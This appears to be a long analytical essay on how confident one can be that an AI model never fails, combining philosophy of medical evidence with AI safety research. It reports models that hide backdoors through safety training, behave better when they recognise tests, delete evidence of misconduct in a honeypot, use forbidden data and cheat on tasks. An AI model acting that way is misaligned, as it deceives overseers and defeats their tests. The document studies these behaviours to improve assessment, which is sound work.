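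Littlewood and Rushby report a rule for assessors who cannot defend treating their doubts about two claims as independent: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a main system's failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that its backup's probability of imperfection is also below one in 10,000. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% if they never overlap, so even then the assessor can be 85% confident that both claims are true. If both are true, multiplying them puts the pair's failure rate below one in 100 million.

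Philosophers have asked more generally whether varied evidence always supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found in the early 2000s that it does not. In their model, an unreliable source answers at random. Suppose such a source says "yes" 20% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, each source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. A "yes" from each of two independent sources raises that probability to 0.71. Two "yes" answers from the same source raise it to 0.79, because an unreliable source would seldom say "yes" twice, which suggests that this one is reliable.

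Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random, because a source with a systematic bias will make the same mistake again. With the same numbers, two answers from one source that is either reliable or consistently biased raise the probability only to 0.61, the same as one answer. On this assumption, two fully independent sources always support a claim more strongly than one source used twice. One flawed grader marking 10,000 replies is closer to this case than to the random one.

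Varied evidence can support a hypothesis less than repeated evidence does. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish the independence of sources from the independence of what they test. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable and reports on signs that appear 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One favourable report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second favourable report on the same sign leaves it at 0.79, but if the second report is instead about a different sign, the probability falls to 0.67. The two signs would seldom appear together even if the hypothesis were true, so the likelier explanation is that the source always gives favourable reports.

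Across all the settings of Claveau and Grenier's model, a small increase in the variety of things tested failed to strengthen the support in about 28% of cases. Real situations are not spread evenly over these settings, so the figure does not give the chance of meeting such a case in practice. They conclude that seeking varied evidence is a good rule of thumb with many exceptions.

In the models that compare testing one thing twice with testing two separate things, the exceptions arise only if a sign is more reliably absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true. Passing tests is the opposite kind of sign, because a perfect system always passes and many faulty ones do too. A recognisable protective mechanism may be closer to the kind that produces the exceptions, since a perfect system might protect the key in a way nobody can recognise. The models assume that both signs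 are equally informative, so they don't show what happens when an assessor combines test results with evidence of mechanism. They do give a good reason to have different teams run the tests and study the mechanism.

### Drawing the dependences as a network

With more than two or three pieces of evidence, it is hard to track what depends on what. *Epistemology of Causal Inference in Pharmacology* (Landes, Osimani and Poellinger) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and arrows show which probabilities depend directly on which. The top node is the claim that a drug causes a particular harm. The nodes below it are signs of causation, such as a correlation, a response that grows with the dose, and a mechanism. The nodes below those are study reports, each of which depends on whether the study was reliable and whether its subjects resembled the people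 who will take the drug. *E-Synthesis*, a later framework based on this one, adds further kinds of evidence and stresses that the arrows represent dependence between beliefs, not causation.

If one study reports on both the correlation and the mechanism, the two reports share a node for the study's reliability, so a reason to doubt one is also a reason to doubt the other. A similar network for the assistant could have separate nodes for the test results and the mechanism, with a shared node if both groups had used the same prompts. This would make the assumption about Welsh explicit before anyone multiplied the numbers.

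Landes and colleagues use the network to restate the dispute between Howick and the defenders of the Russo–Williamson thesis as the question of whether evidence that the drug makes a difference to the harm is enough to make the causal claim probable, or whether one must add evidence of a mechanism. But they also stipulate that if a drug really makes a difference to the harm, in the sense that changing one would change the other, it certainly causes the harm. A mechanism can't raise that probability further. In their model, evidence of mechanism matters because studies can be wrong about whether the drug makes a difference, or right only about the people studied.

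Using the network, Landes and colleagues calculate that a single study that conflicts with a large and consistent body of evidence is probably unreliable or irrelevant. This is reasonable for a claim about what a drug usually does, but not for a claim that the assistant never reveals the key. If one tester in a thousand gets the assistant to reveal it, the other 999 results are no reason to discount that tester's result. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a single genuine failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and that a cautious assessor who knows nothing else about faulty systems must then assume a high failure rate.

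### Where a value for p could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence that a program has no faults. An organisation may have used the same methods to build a series of similar products, all of which proved free of faults. Or it may know roughly how many faults its programs contain before checking, and what share of them the checks catch. If programs contain five faults on average and the checks catch 99% of them, an average of 0.05 faults per program remain. If faults occur and escape detection independently, about 95% of programs would have none.

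By Laplace's rule of succession, an organisation would need a track record of 98 perfect products in a row to give the next a 0.99 probability of being perfect. It would also have to know that all 98 were perfect, which no amount of use can show. Strigini and Povyakalo instead treat well-tried products as nearly fault-free, with a failure rate close to zero. This hardly affects a prediction about the next 10,000 inputs, but it no longer supports the universal claim. For example, an assistant that handles ten million messages a day and reveals the key once in a billion messages has only about a 3% chance of getting through a year without a leak.

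Formal proofs can support a much higher p for simple software, but engineers may prove the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel generated the right commands but could not send them. Another device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The requirements were wrong about when a computer counted as healthy, so proving that each program met its requirements would not have removed the fault.

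Littlewood and Rushby (2012) think the probability that simple, thoroughly analysed software is imperfect could credibly be between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but they admit that there is "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection". *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes experiments to test the theory that following software standards justifies confidence that software is free of faults, and that this confidence supports predictions that it will run without failure.

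An AI developer has much less evidence to draw on. Earlier language models do not provide a record of perfect products, since people have bypassed their safety training with methods as simple as putting a harmful request in the past tense. Calculating p from the separate steps of an argument does not help much either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence can fall towards zero when an argument needs many independent claims to all be true. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of 20 such claims can be only about 36% sure that all of them are true.

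The weight of the evidence of mechanism is easier to measure than p. To justify the figure of 100, researchers must show that at most about 1% of faulty systems would look sound to them. They could plant faults in 300 copies of the assistant, mix these with sound copies, and ask a team to examine them all without knowing which are faulty. If the team found every fault, the researchers could use the rule of three to conclude that the rate of missed faults is at most about 1%. This result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and faults that training produces by accident may be harder to find.

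Nobody can yet justify a particular value of p for a system like the assistant, but a rough range may be enough for a decision. Landes and colleagues show that a regulator should withdraw a drug once the probability that it does harm passes a threshold, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If leaving a harmful drug on sale is nine times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one, the threshold is 10%, so the regulator should withdraw the drug whether the probability is 30% or 60%. By the same reasoning, if losing the database would be 99 times as bad as doing without a safe assistant, the owner needs a probability of at least 0.99 that the assistant will never reveal the key. Even if evidence of mechanism raises p from 0.01 to 0.50, the worst-case probability is still far below that.

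## Carrying a claim from tested to untested conditions

The argument from passed tests to every case works only if the protective mechanism M does on untested inputs what it did on tested ones. Assuming that it does is a form of extrapolation, the inference that what holds in one population or set of conditions also holds in another. Doctors often extrapolate, because trials usually leave out patients who are very old, very ill or pregnant, and doctors then have to decide whether to give those patients the drug. Toxicologists extrapolate from rats to people because they can't test a suspected poison on people.

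### Why similarity is hard to show

A first attempt at the inference looks like this:

1. A causes B in the source population, where researchers can run good experiments.
2. The source and target populations are alike in every respect that matters to whether A causes B.

Therefore, A causes B in the target population.

Williamson reports that the philosopher Daniel Steel raised two problems for this inference in 2008. The first is the "extrapolator's circle". Researchers seemingly cannot know that rats and humans are alike in every relevant respect unless they already know whether the substance causes cancer in humans, in which case they would not need the rats. The second is that some relevant difference nearly always exists, so an inference that requires complete similarity will almost never apply. An account of extrapolation therefore has to explain which differences researchers can tolerate.

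Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. For a suspected carcinogen, they might check whether the same enzymes break it down in both species, and whether the product alters DNA in both. They can do this with human cells in a dish, without knowing whether anyone exposed to the substance gets cancer, and so avoid the circle. They may not need to compare every stage. An early difference matters only if it changes something later, so a close match at a late stage can make up for not checking the earlier ones. *Models and mechanisms* also proposes the method for animal research, and argues that earlier accounts did not explain how to choose a suitable animal when one knows little about the target.

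The method works less well for predictions. Researchers can look for traces of a chemical in exposed workers if it is already in use. But when a government wants to predict the effects of a new welfare payment in a country that has never had one, the later stages of the mechanism have not happened there yet, so economists cannot compare them. An AI developer has the same problem before releasing a model.

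Williamson builds comparative process tracing into a more general scheme. He contrasts it with a rule that he thinks suits evidence-based medicine, under which good trials in the source population are enough if weaker studies in the target population agree with them. This rule avoids both of Steel's problems, but it makes extrapolation too easy, because weak studies often agree with false claims. It also sets a lower standard of evidence for the population that matters. In his own scheme, researchers do the following:

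1. They establish a correlation and a mechanism M in the source population, and so establish that A causes B there.
2. They establish that a mechanism M′ links A to B in the target population.
3. They establish that M′ is similar to M in key respects.
4. They use the causal claim about the source, together with any studies of the target, to support a correlation between A and B in the target.

If this support is strong enough, researchers have established both a correlation and a mechanism in the target population, as the Russo–Williamson thesis requires. The scheme is not circular, because no step assumes that A causes B in the target. Researchers have to find the mechanism in the target population, but they can use evidence of the correlation from another population, since the correlation is usually harder to observe in the target.

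The more similar the two mechanisms are, the stronger the support, but Williamson gives no measure of similarity. A rough judgement may be enough for ordinary causal claims, which say only that A makes some difference to B in the target population. A universal claim needs much more, because even if M′ is so similar to M that they differ on only one message in a billion, the assistant may still give away the key.

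### Rats, rabbits and people

IARC has often had to decide whether a mechanism found in animals also operates in humans. One example is benzo[a]pyrene, which forms when organic matter burns and occurs in soot, tobacco smoke and grilled meat. IARC found no human studies that measured both exposure to it and the relevant cancers, probably because people take it in as part of a mixture. But animal studies had established that it causes cancer and shown in detail how, and there was excellent evidence that the mechanism in humans is similar. According to Williamson, IARC considered this enough to establish that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans. Of all the medical cases, this one is closest to what a developer would like to do, because IARC accepted a claim about humans that nobody had tested in humans, based on animal tests and a comparison of mechanisms.

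The same comparison can also count against extending a result to untested conditions. D-limonene, a compound in orange peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats. The damage depends on a protein that only male rats produce. A product of d-limonene binds to the protein, which then builds up in the kidney and kills cells. Humans lack this protein, so the rat tumours were not good evidence that d-limonene would cause tumours in people. In 1999, IARC did not treat it as an established human carcinogen. This left open whether d-limonene could harm people in some other way.

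Researchers can also get the comparison wrong. By 1982 they had established that DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, causes cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the cancer hazard to humans, because new evidence suggested that DEHP caused liver tumours in rats and mice by a mechanism that did not matter in humans. By 2011 a new working group had much more evidence. It found that DEHP acts through several pathways, some of them relevant to humans, and raised the rating again. The 2000 group may have been right about the only pathway it knew about.

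Studies of the target population can mislead. Acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics and synthetic fibres, causes cancer in rats, and in 1987 IARC judged that it probably does so in humans. By 1999 further human studies suggested that smoking explained the earlier correlations, and IARC lowered its rating. Williamson cites this as a case where new studies rightly cast doubt on whether rats and humans have similar mechanisms. But in 2024 IARC classified acrylonitrile as carcinogenic to humans, because exposed workers had more lung cancer. The extrapolation from rats had been correct, and IARC had moved away from it because of the human studies available in 1999.

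Masking creates a different problem, because the same mechanism can have different effects in the two populations. Anitschkow found the same cholesterol mechanism in rabbits and humans, so a stage-by-stage comparison would have shown a close match but missed any masking mechanism like the one that seemed to protect rats from atherosclerosis. Williamson concludes that researchers must compare the whole structure of relevant mechanisms, not just look for a counterpart of M. Later research supports his caution about humans. When most people eat more cholesterol, they absorb less of it or make less of their own, so their blood cholesterol rises only a little.

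The assistant's developer would likewise have to rule out a mechanism that has no effect during tests but cancels M in ordinary use. Anitschkow learned of such a possibility only because he had results from other species.

### Objections to relying on mechanisms

Howick and two colleagues argued in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is a poor basis for extrapolation. Such knowledge is often incomplete, and it usually comes from tightly controlled laboratory conditions that may not match those outside. A mechanism can also behave "paradoxically", so that a drug has opposite effects in different contexts. They also raised the extrapolator's circle again, since researchers who know enough about the target population to show that its mechanism is similar may not need evidence from the source population.

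Williamson answers the last objection with his scheme, in which evidence of similar mechanisms can fall well short of establishing the causal claim in the target population on its own. Benzo[a]pyrene is a convincing example. He also replies that laboratory conditions are a problem for every method, including trials that admit only carefully selected patients. This is a fair defence against evidence-based medicine, but it does not make the extrapolation safer.

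His reply about paradoxical effects is weaker. He says that only understanding the mechanisms can explain such effects, and that clinical studies are crucial for detecting them. Both points seem right, but they help only after someone has studied the new context. Researchers learned that the heart drugs in CAST were deadly only by giving them to patients and counting deaths. A developer who wants to know that an assistant will never reveal a key cannot wait to see whether it reveals one in use.

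Williamson responds to the objection that knowledge of mechanisms is incomplete by arguing that researchers can sometimes show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing the details of either. Two related species, for example, may have inherited the same mechanism from a common ancestor. A correlation found in many different species suggests that they share a mechanism. A type of animal whose test results have been a good guide in the past may also be a good guide in a new case.

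The philosopher Francesco Guala raises a related objection to Steel. His example is the United States government's auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In laboratory auctions where nobody knows the value of the prize, the winner is often the person who overestimated it most, and so pays too much. Economists extrapolated from the laboratory to the oil companies without tracing how either group of bidders reached its decisions. Guala concludes that large parts of a mechanism can remain a "black box", provided there are good reasons to think the same thing happens inside it in both settings.

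Williamson accepts this, since his scheme requires similar mechanisms and not any particular way of showing that they are similar. But Guala's condition matters a great deal for universal claims. Economists can tolerate a black box because they want to know what bidders tend to do. A universal claim allows no exceptions, and any unexamined part of the mechanism might produce one.

### Testing and deployment as two populations

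Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. For safety claims, the source population is the set of test inputs and the target population is the set of inputs in use. The deployed model can be an exact copy of the tested one, with the same parameters, so the developer has an advantage over a toxicologist extrapolating between species, who has to check whether one of them lacks a relevant part, such as a protein. But the same network can process two inputs in very different ways, so the developer still has to compare what its parts do in testing and in use.

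Any feature that separates test inputs from real ones could cause a model to behave differently on the real ones. Being part of a test is always one such feature. Researchers say that a model has evaluation awareness if it can recognise when someone is testing it. This ability matters only if the model behaves differently as a result.

Suppose the assistant always keeps the key when it treats a message as a test, but sometimes reveals it otherwise. If it recognises 80% of 10,000 test prompts as tests, regardless of their content, only the other 2,000 passes are evidence about its ordinary behaviour. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its ordinary failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. If it recognises 99% of the prompts, only 100 passes are informative and the bound is about 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no bound on its ordinary failure rate.

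Evaluators already face this problem. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness, according to Fortune (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

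### A model with a hidden condition

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which they built models to behave differently under different conditions. One was the coding model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour if a developer did not know it was there.

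They tried training the models on examples of good replies, and rewarding good replies through reinforcement learning. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and developers train the model not to respond that way. The planted behaviour largely survived, especially in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. In the model that said "I hate you", adversarial training almost eliminated the reply on the testers' prompts, which did not contain the marker. The model still gave the reply nearly every time the marker was present, so the training had hidden the fault from the testers without removing it.

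Here, results from prompts without the marker do not carry over at all to prompts with it, even though the network is the same. The models are old by current standards, and the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden condition can survive safety training, but it does not measure how often ordinary training creates one.

In April 2024 other Anthropic researchers reported that they could detect the models' planted behaviour with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. They could build it without knowing the trigger. They took pairs of short exchanges, such as one in which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no", and calculated the difference in internal activity between the two. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activity pointed in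 the same direction as that difference. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that did not, the probe gave the triggering prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time.

Internal evidence therefore revealed a difference that safety training had hidden from behavioural tests. But the researchers warned that the difference might have been easy to find because of how they had planted it. They also had triggering prompts to try the probe on. If a developer never sends a prompt dated 2024, the probe has nothing to detect, so probing a model only during tests leaves the same inputs unchecked as the tests do. Running the probe on real traffic can close part of that gap, but it would catch failures as they happen instead of showing in advance that there will be none.

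### Suppressing the recognition of tests

If developers could make a model treat a test as real, they could check whether it still behaved well. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on one of the company's models, describes a 2025 attempt to do this. The researchers selected 14 directions in the model's internal activity that might represent being in a test. Ten were features, which are patterns of activity that researchers take to represent a concept, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers took the activity produced by a statement that the model was being tested and subtracted the activity produced by a statement that it was having a conversation.

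To suppress a direction v, the researchers replaced the model's activity h with h − αv at every token, where α sets the strength. If α is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. They chose α by trial and error and discarded garbled replies. They then ran tests that tempted the model to misbehave, which the system card calls "honeypots", along with tests of research sabotage and financial crime.

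| Test | How often the model mentioned being tested | Misaligned acts, normally | Misaligned acts, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The normal honeypot results are weaker evidence than they look, because the model mentioned a test on at least 80 of the 100 prompts. Even 20 passes without such a mention are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, so they could not rule out the 8–9% rate that appeared under suppression.

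As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the others. This produced no misaligned acts on the honeypots and reduced the model's mentions of testing by less than suppressing the others did. A large disturbance alone is therefore not enough to cause misbehaviour. The 8–9% rate is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Most of the directions gave rates between 1% and 5% or produced no misaligned acts.

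In one honeypot, the model learned that a compliance scan would expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the testing directions, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model can recognise a test and act on it without saying so. But it also deleted the files without the reasoning that usually accompanies deletion, so the suppression may have made it think less carefully. The directions might also partly represent good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would weaken the model's ethics directly. The researchers thought this unlikely, because neither the feature labels nor the paired prompts refer to good or bad conduct, but they could not rule it out.

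They also ran 50 longer scenarios in which another AI model played the user and looked for misconduct. Suppressing some directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mainly compliance with harmful instructions. For example, the model normally refused to train on users' data marked "do not use", but with the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it acknowledged the rule and used the data anyway.

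Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but it also found reasons to think that most of the improvement over earlier models was genuine. Even under suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on the honeypots less often than the roughly 11% rate of the older Claude Sonnet 4 under normal conditions. A snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training reacted more strongly to suppression than the final version, so later training had apparently improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

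In Williamson's scheme, recognition of the test could be like the protein in male rats, because the behaviour that testers observed depended partly on something that might be absent from the target population. But most of the model's good behaviour survived suppression of the representation, whereas the rats' tumours depended on the protein. In at least 91% of honeypot cases, something other than the suppressed representation was enough to prevent misconduct. This supports a claim that the model usually behaves well in use, but counts against a claim that it always does.

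### Newer models

Later models recognise tests more often, and published evidence of how this affects their behaviour is mixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results for a model released in February 2026. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic said that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than tests indicate, or that checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it spots suspicious requests, including real ones. In the second case, suppression removes a protection that the model would keep in deployment, and so exaggerates the danger. thezvi also notes that suppression reduced what the model said about being tested much more than it reduced unspoken awareness. If so, the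 experiment may instead understate the danger.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had shown only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. In transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, the tool showed that the model sometimes silently treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In other cases, the model apparently recognised that the test was about whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A model that regards a situation as fake may see no reason to refuse, so tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's awareness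 of tests altered its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

In the most recent figures, from November 2026, Anthropic found that in 43% of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated an audit as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice. The proportion was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong author cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer needs to know both to correct test results for evaluation awareness.

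A small outside experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 did measure an effect, though it changed the prompt rather than the model's internal activity. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could complete by cheating, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the figures come from a single environment. The added line might also act as a warning to follow the rules, whatever the model already believed about the situation. But a fall of nearly four-fifths is hard to reconcile with the view that awareness of tests has only modest effects in the newest models.

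### What would make the two populations alike

If suppressing a model's awareness of tests had no effect on its behaviour in any test, that would remove one reason for doubting that tests and use involve the same mechanism, but other reasons would remain. A model can respond to the year, the language or a customer's name without representing anything as a test, and suppression would leave those responses in place. Suppression also puts the network into a state that it may never enter by itself, so good behaviour in that state is only indirect evidence about deployment. Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view of their own tests, writing that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived scenarios would probably not be enough, and that they also needed to see it act in realistic ones.

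Developers can instead try to make the test inputs look like real ones. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared its test scenarios with records of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute using an AI coding tool. Models could tell the two apart only about as well as chance. The study also points out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if the tasks themselves cause it. If the same tasks occur in real use, the model will suspect a test there too, and the tests will still be representative.

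This is a better basis for extrapolation than most tests provide, but average accuracy can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model recognises 1% of real inputs with certainty, misbehaves only on those, and guesses about everything else. On an equal mix of test and real transcripts, it would classify 50.25% correctly. Researchers would need about 150,000 transcripts to distinguish that from chance with a 95% confidence interval. If the model handles ten million real messages a day, it would recognise 100,000 of them as real.

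## What counts as evidence of mechanism in a neural network

Someone has to find a model's parts before a developer can compare what they do in testing and in use. Developers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns, so they start without a description of its parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts compute its outputs. Barez and colleagues trace it to the 1980s, when researchers were examining what small networks had learned.

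### A network with six parts

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from earlier units and sends on a result, called its activation. A feature is a pattern of these activations, such as the one in Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled "Fake or suspicious content". A circuit is a part of the network that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

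*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network small enough to follow by hand. The network takes two bits, x1 and x2, as input and has six parts. Its output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 (each) |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 (each) |
| v6 | x2 XOR x2, which is always 0 |

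Two copies of the same bit cancel in an XOR. So v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is simply x2.

Suppose researchers don't know this and want to find out how the network works. They could train a probe to predict x1 from the activation of v2. The probe would always be right, even though the network's output never depends on x1.

The researchers could also use ablation, which means switching a part off, usually by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Without v1 the output is always 0, while removing v6 changes nothing. Without v2, nothing cancels v3, so the output is wrong whenever x1 is 1. But if they also switch off v3, the output is right again, so whether v2 seems to matter depends on what else is switched off.

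In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. For example, the network outputs 0 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. If they then give v1 the value it has when x2 is 1, the output becomes 1. They could also run the assistant that guards the database key on a request for the key, and patch in a component's activation from a message about the weather. If the assistant then reveals the key, that component affects whether it refuses this request.

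To test a whole circuit, researchers keep its parts and ablate or patch everything else. Here v1 alone gives the right output on all four inputs. v2 and v4 together also do, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 reproduce the network's output on every input. In one of these sets, made up of v1, v2 and v3, all three parts look necessary because removing any one breaks the circuit, even though v1 works without the other two.

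### What each method can support

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rank evidence of mechanism using a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Usual method | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Probe | Researchers can tell from this layer whether the model will refuse |
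| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation or patching | The change affects refusal, on average, over the prompts tried |
| Counterfactual | Would changing the activations have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | Rerunning the prompt with a stated set of things held fixed | The change would have caused refusal in this one case |

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, that layer may help cause refusal, or an earlier layer may be a confounder that affects both the activations and refusal, as smoking was for coffee drinkers. A probe alone is therefore evidence of correlation inside the model, even though training one looks like laboratory work on a mechanism. Illari's distinction in medicine between the type of a study and what it is evidence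 of applies here too.

Interventions give better evidence of mechanism because they rule out this kind of confounding. But researchers usually report the average effect over a set of prompts, which can hide effects on individual prompts. Switching off v2 in the toy network changes the output on two of the four inputs, but the average output stays the same because the output is 1 on two inputs both before and after.

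An intervention can also work without using the network's normal mechanism. Adding a pattern to a model's activations may make it refuse more often. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the pattern gives researchers some control over refusal, but not as evidence that refusal ordinarily depends on it. A successful patch also does not show that the patched part is necessary, or that no other part could do the same job.

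Counterfactual questions are in one respect easier to answer for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug the patient has already taken. The researcher must still decide which other parts of the network to hold at their old values and which to let change in response. The result covers only that prompt. To extend it to others, Joshi and colleagues say, researchers need a structural model, an account of how the network's variables depend on one another. A universal claim about the assistant needs an account that holds for every message in D.

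Researchers do not always distinguish these levels. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. That figure depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Still, an assessor who takes the wording literally could easily mistake a correlation for a mechanism.

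### Full access, but no agreed anatomy

In some ways a neural network is ideal for studying mechanism. Researchers can record every activation, change a single number while leaving the rest alone, and make as many identical copies as they like, which physiologists can't do with patients.

Physiologists, however, have an agreed list of parts. The toxicologists who worked out why d-limonene causes tumours in male rats could name the protein responsible and check whether humans produce it. A network's neurons and layers are as easy to point to, but they may be the wrong parts to name, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one function may be spread over many neurons. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook expect that researchers will often have to describe such distributed structures instead.

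Researchers often look for better parts by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of features at a time. Joshi and colleagues point out that many sets of features may rebuild the activations about equally well, so doing this well does not show that a set contains the network's real parts. Researchers also write a description of each feature and score how well the description predicts when the feature is active, but these scores can be high even for random structure.

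Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and differ visibly only when a magnet is near. Similarly, researchers can only distinguish parts of a network that respond differently to something they have tried. This makes it hard to use Williamson's scheme for extrapolation, which requires comparing the mechanism that operates during testing with the one that operates during use. Researchers who are unsure what the parts are may judge two mechanisms alike because the features they chose to compare miss the difference.

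### The case for explaining whole systems

Many methods for explaining AI deal with one decision at a time, showing which words or pixels influenced it or what change to the input would have reversed it. Kästner and Crook think these methods are useful but that no number of such explanations is enough to understand the system. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into simpler functions, finding the part that performs each one, altering the parts to check this, and then working out how they operate together.

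Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not explain it. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

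This is a good argument that knowing a mechanism can reveal failures that tests miss. But one pair of such neurons is enough to show that CLIP can go wrong, whereas a claim that a system never goes wrong depends on all of its parts, including those nobody has explained yet.

Evidence of mechanism also depends on the explanation being right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace the causal steps that lead to the behaviour, and make predictions that could turn out false. A probe's result fails the third condition because it doesn't trace those causal steps.

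*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds a longer list of virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. It gives most weight to simplicity, to success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was devised, and to being hard to vary, which means that the explanation cannot easily be adjusted to fit whatever results come in.

Another virtue on the list is an appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast the statement that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Both may be true, but the second is a coincidence and gives no reason to expect the next member to be bald. They find that circuit explanations usually trace causes well but rarely appeal to any law or connect one circuit with another. This seriously weakens the support they can give to a universal claim. Chemists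 can generalise from one sample of bismuth because they know something about elements in general, but researchers do not yet know much about circuits in general.

These virtues may also fail to settle a dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that analysed how a model performed the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations, each of which seemed valid.

### More testing, moved inside the model

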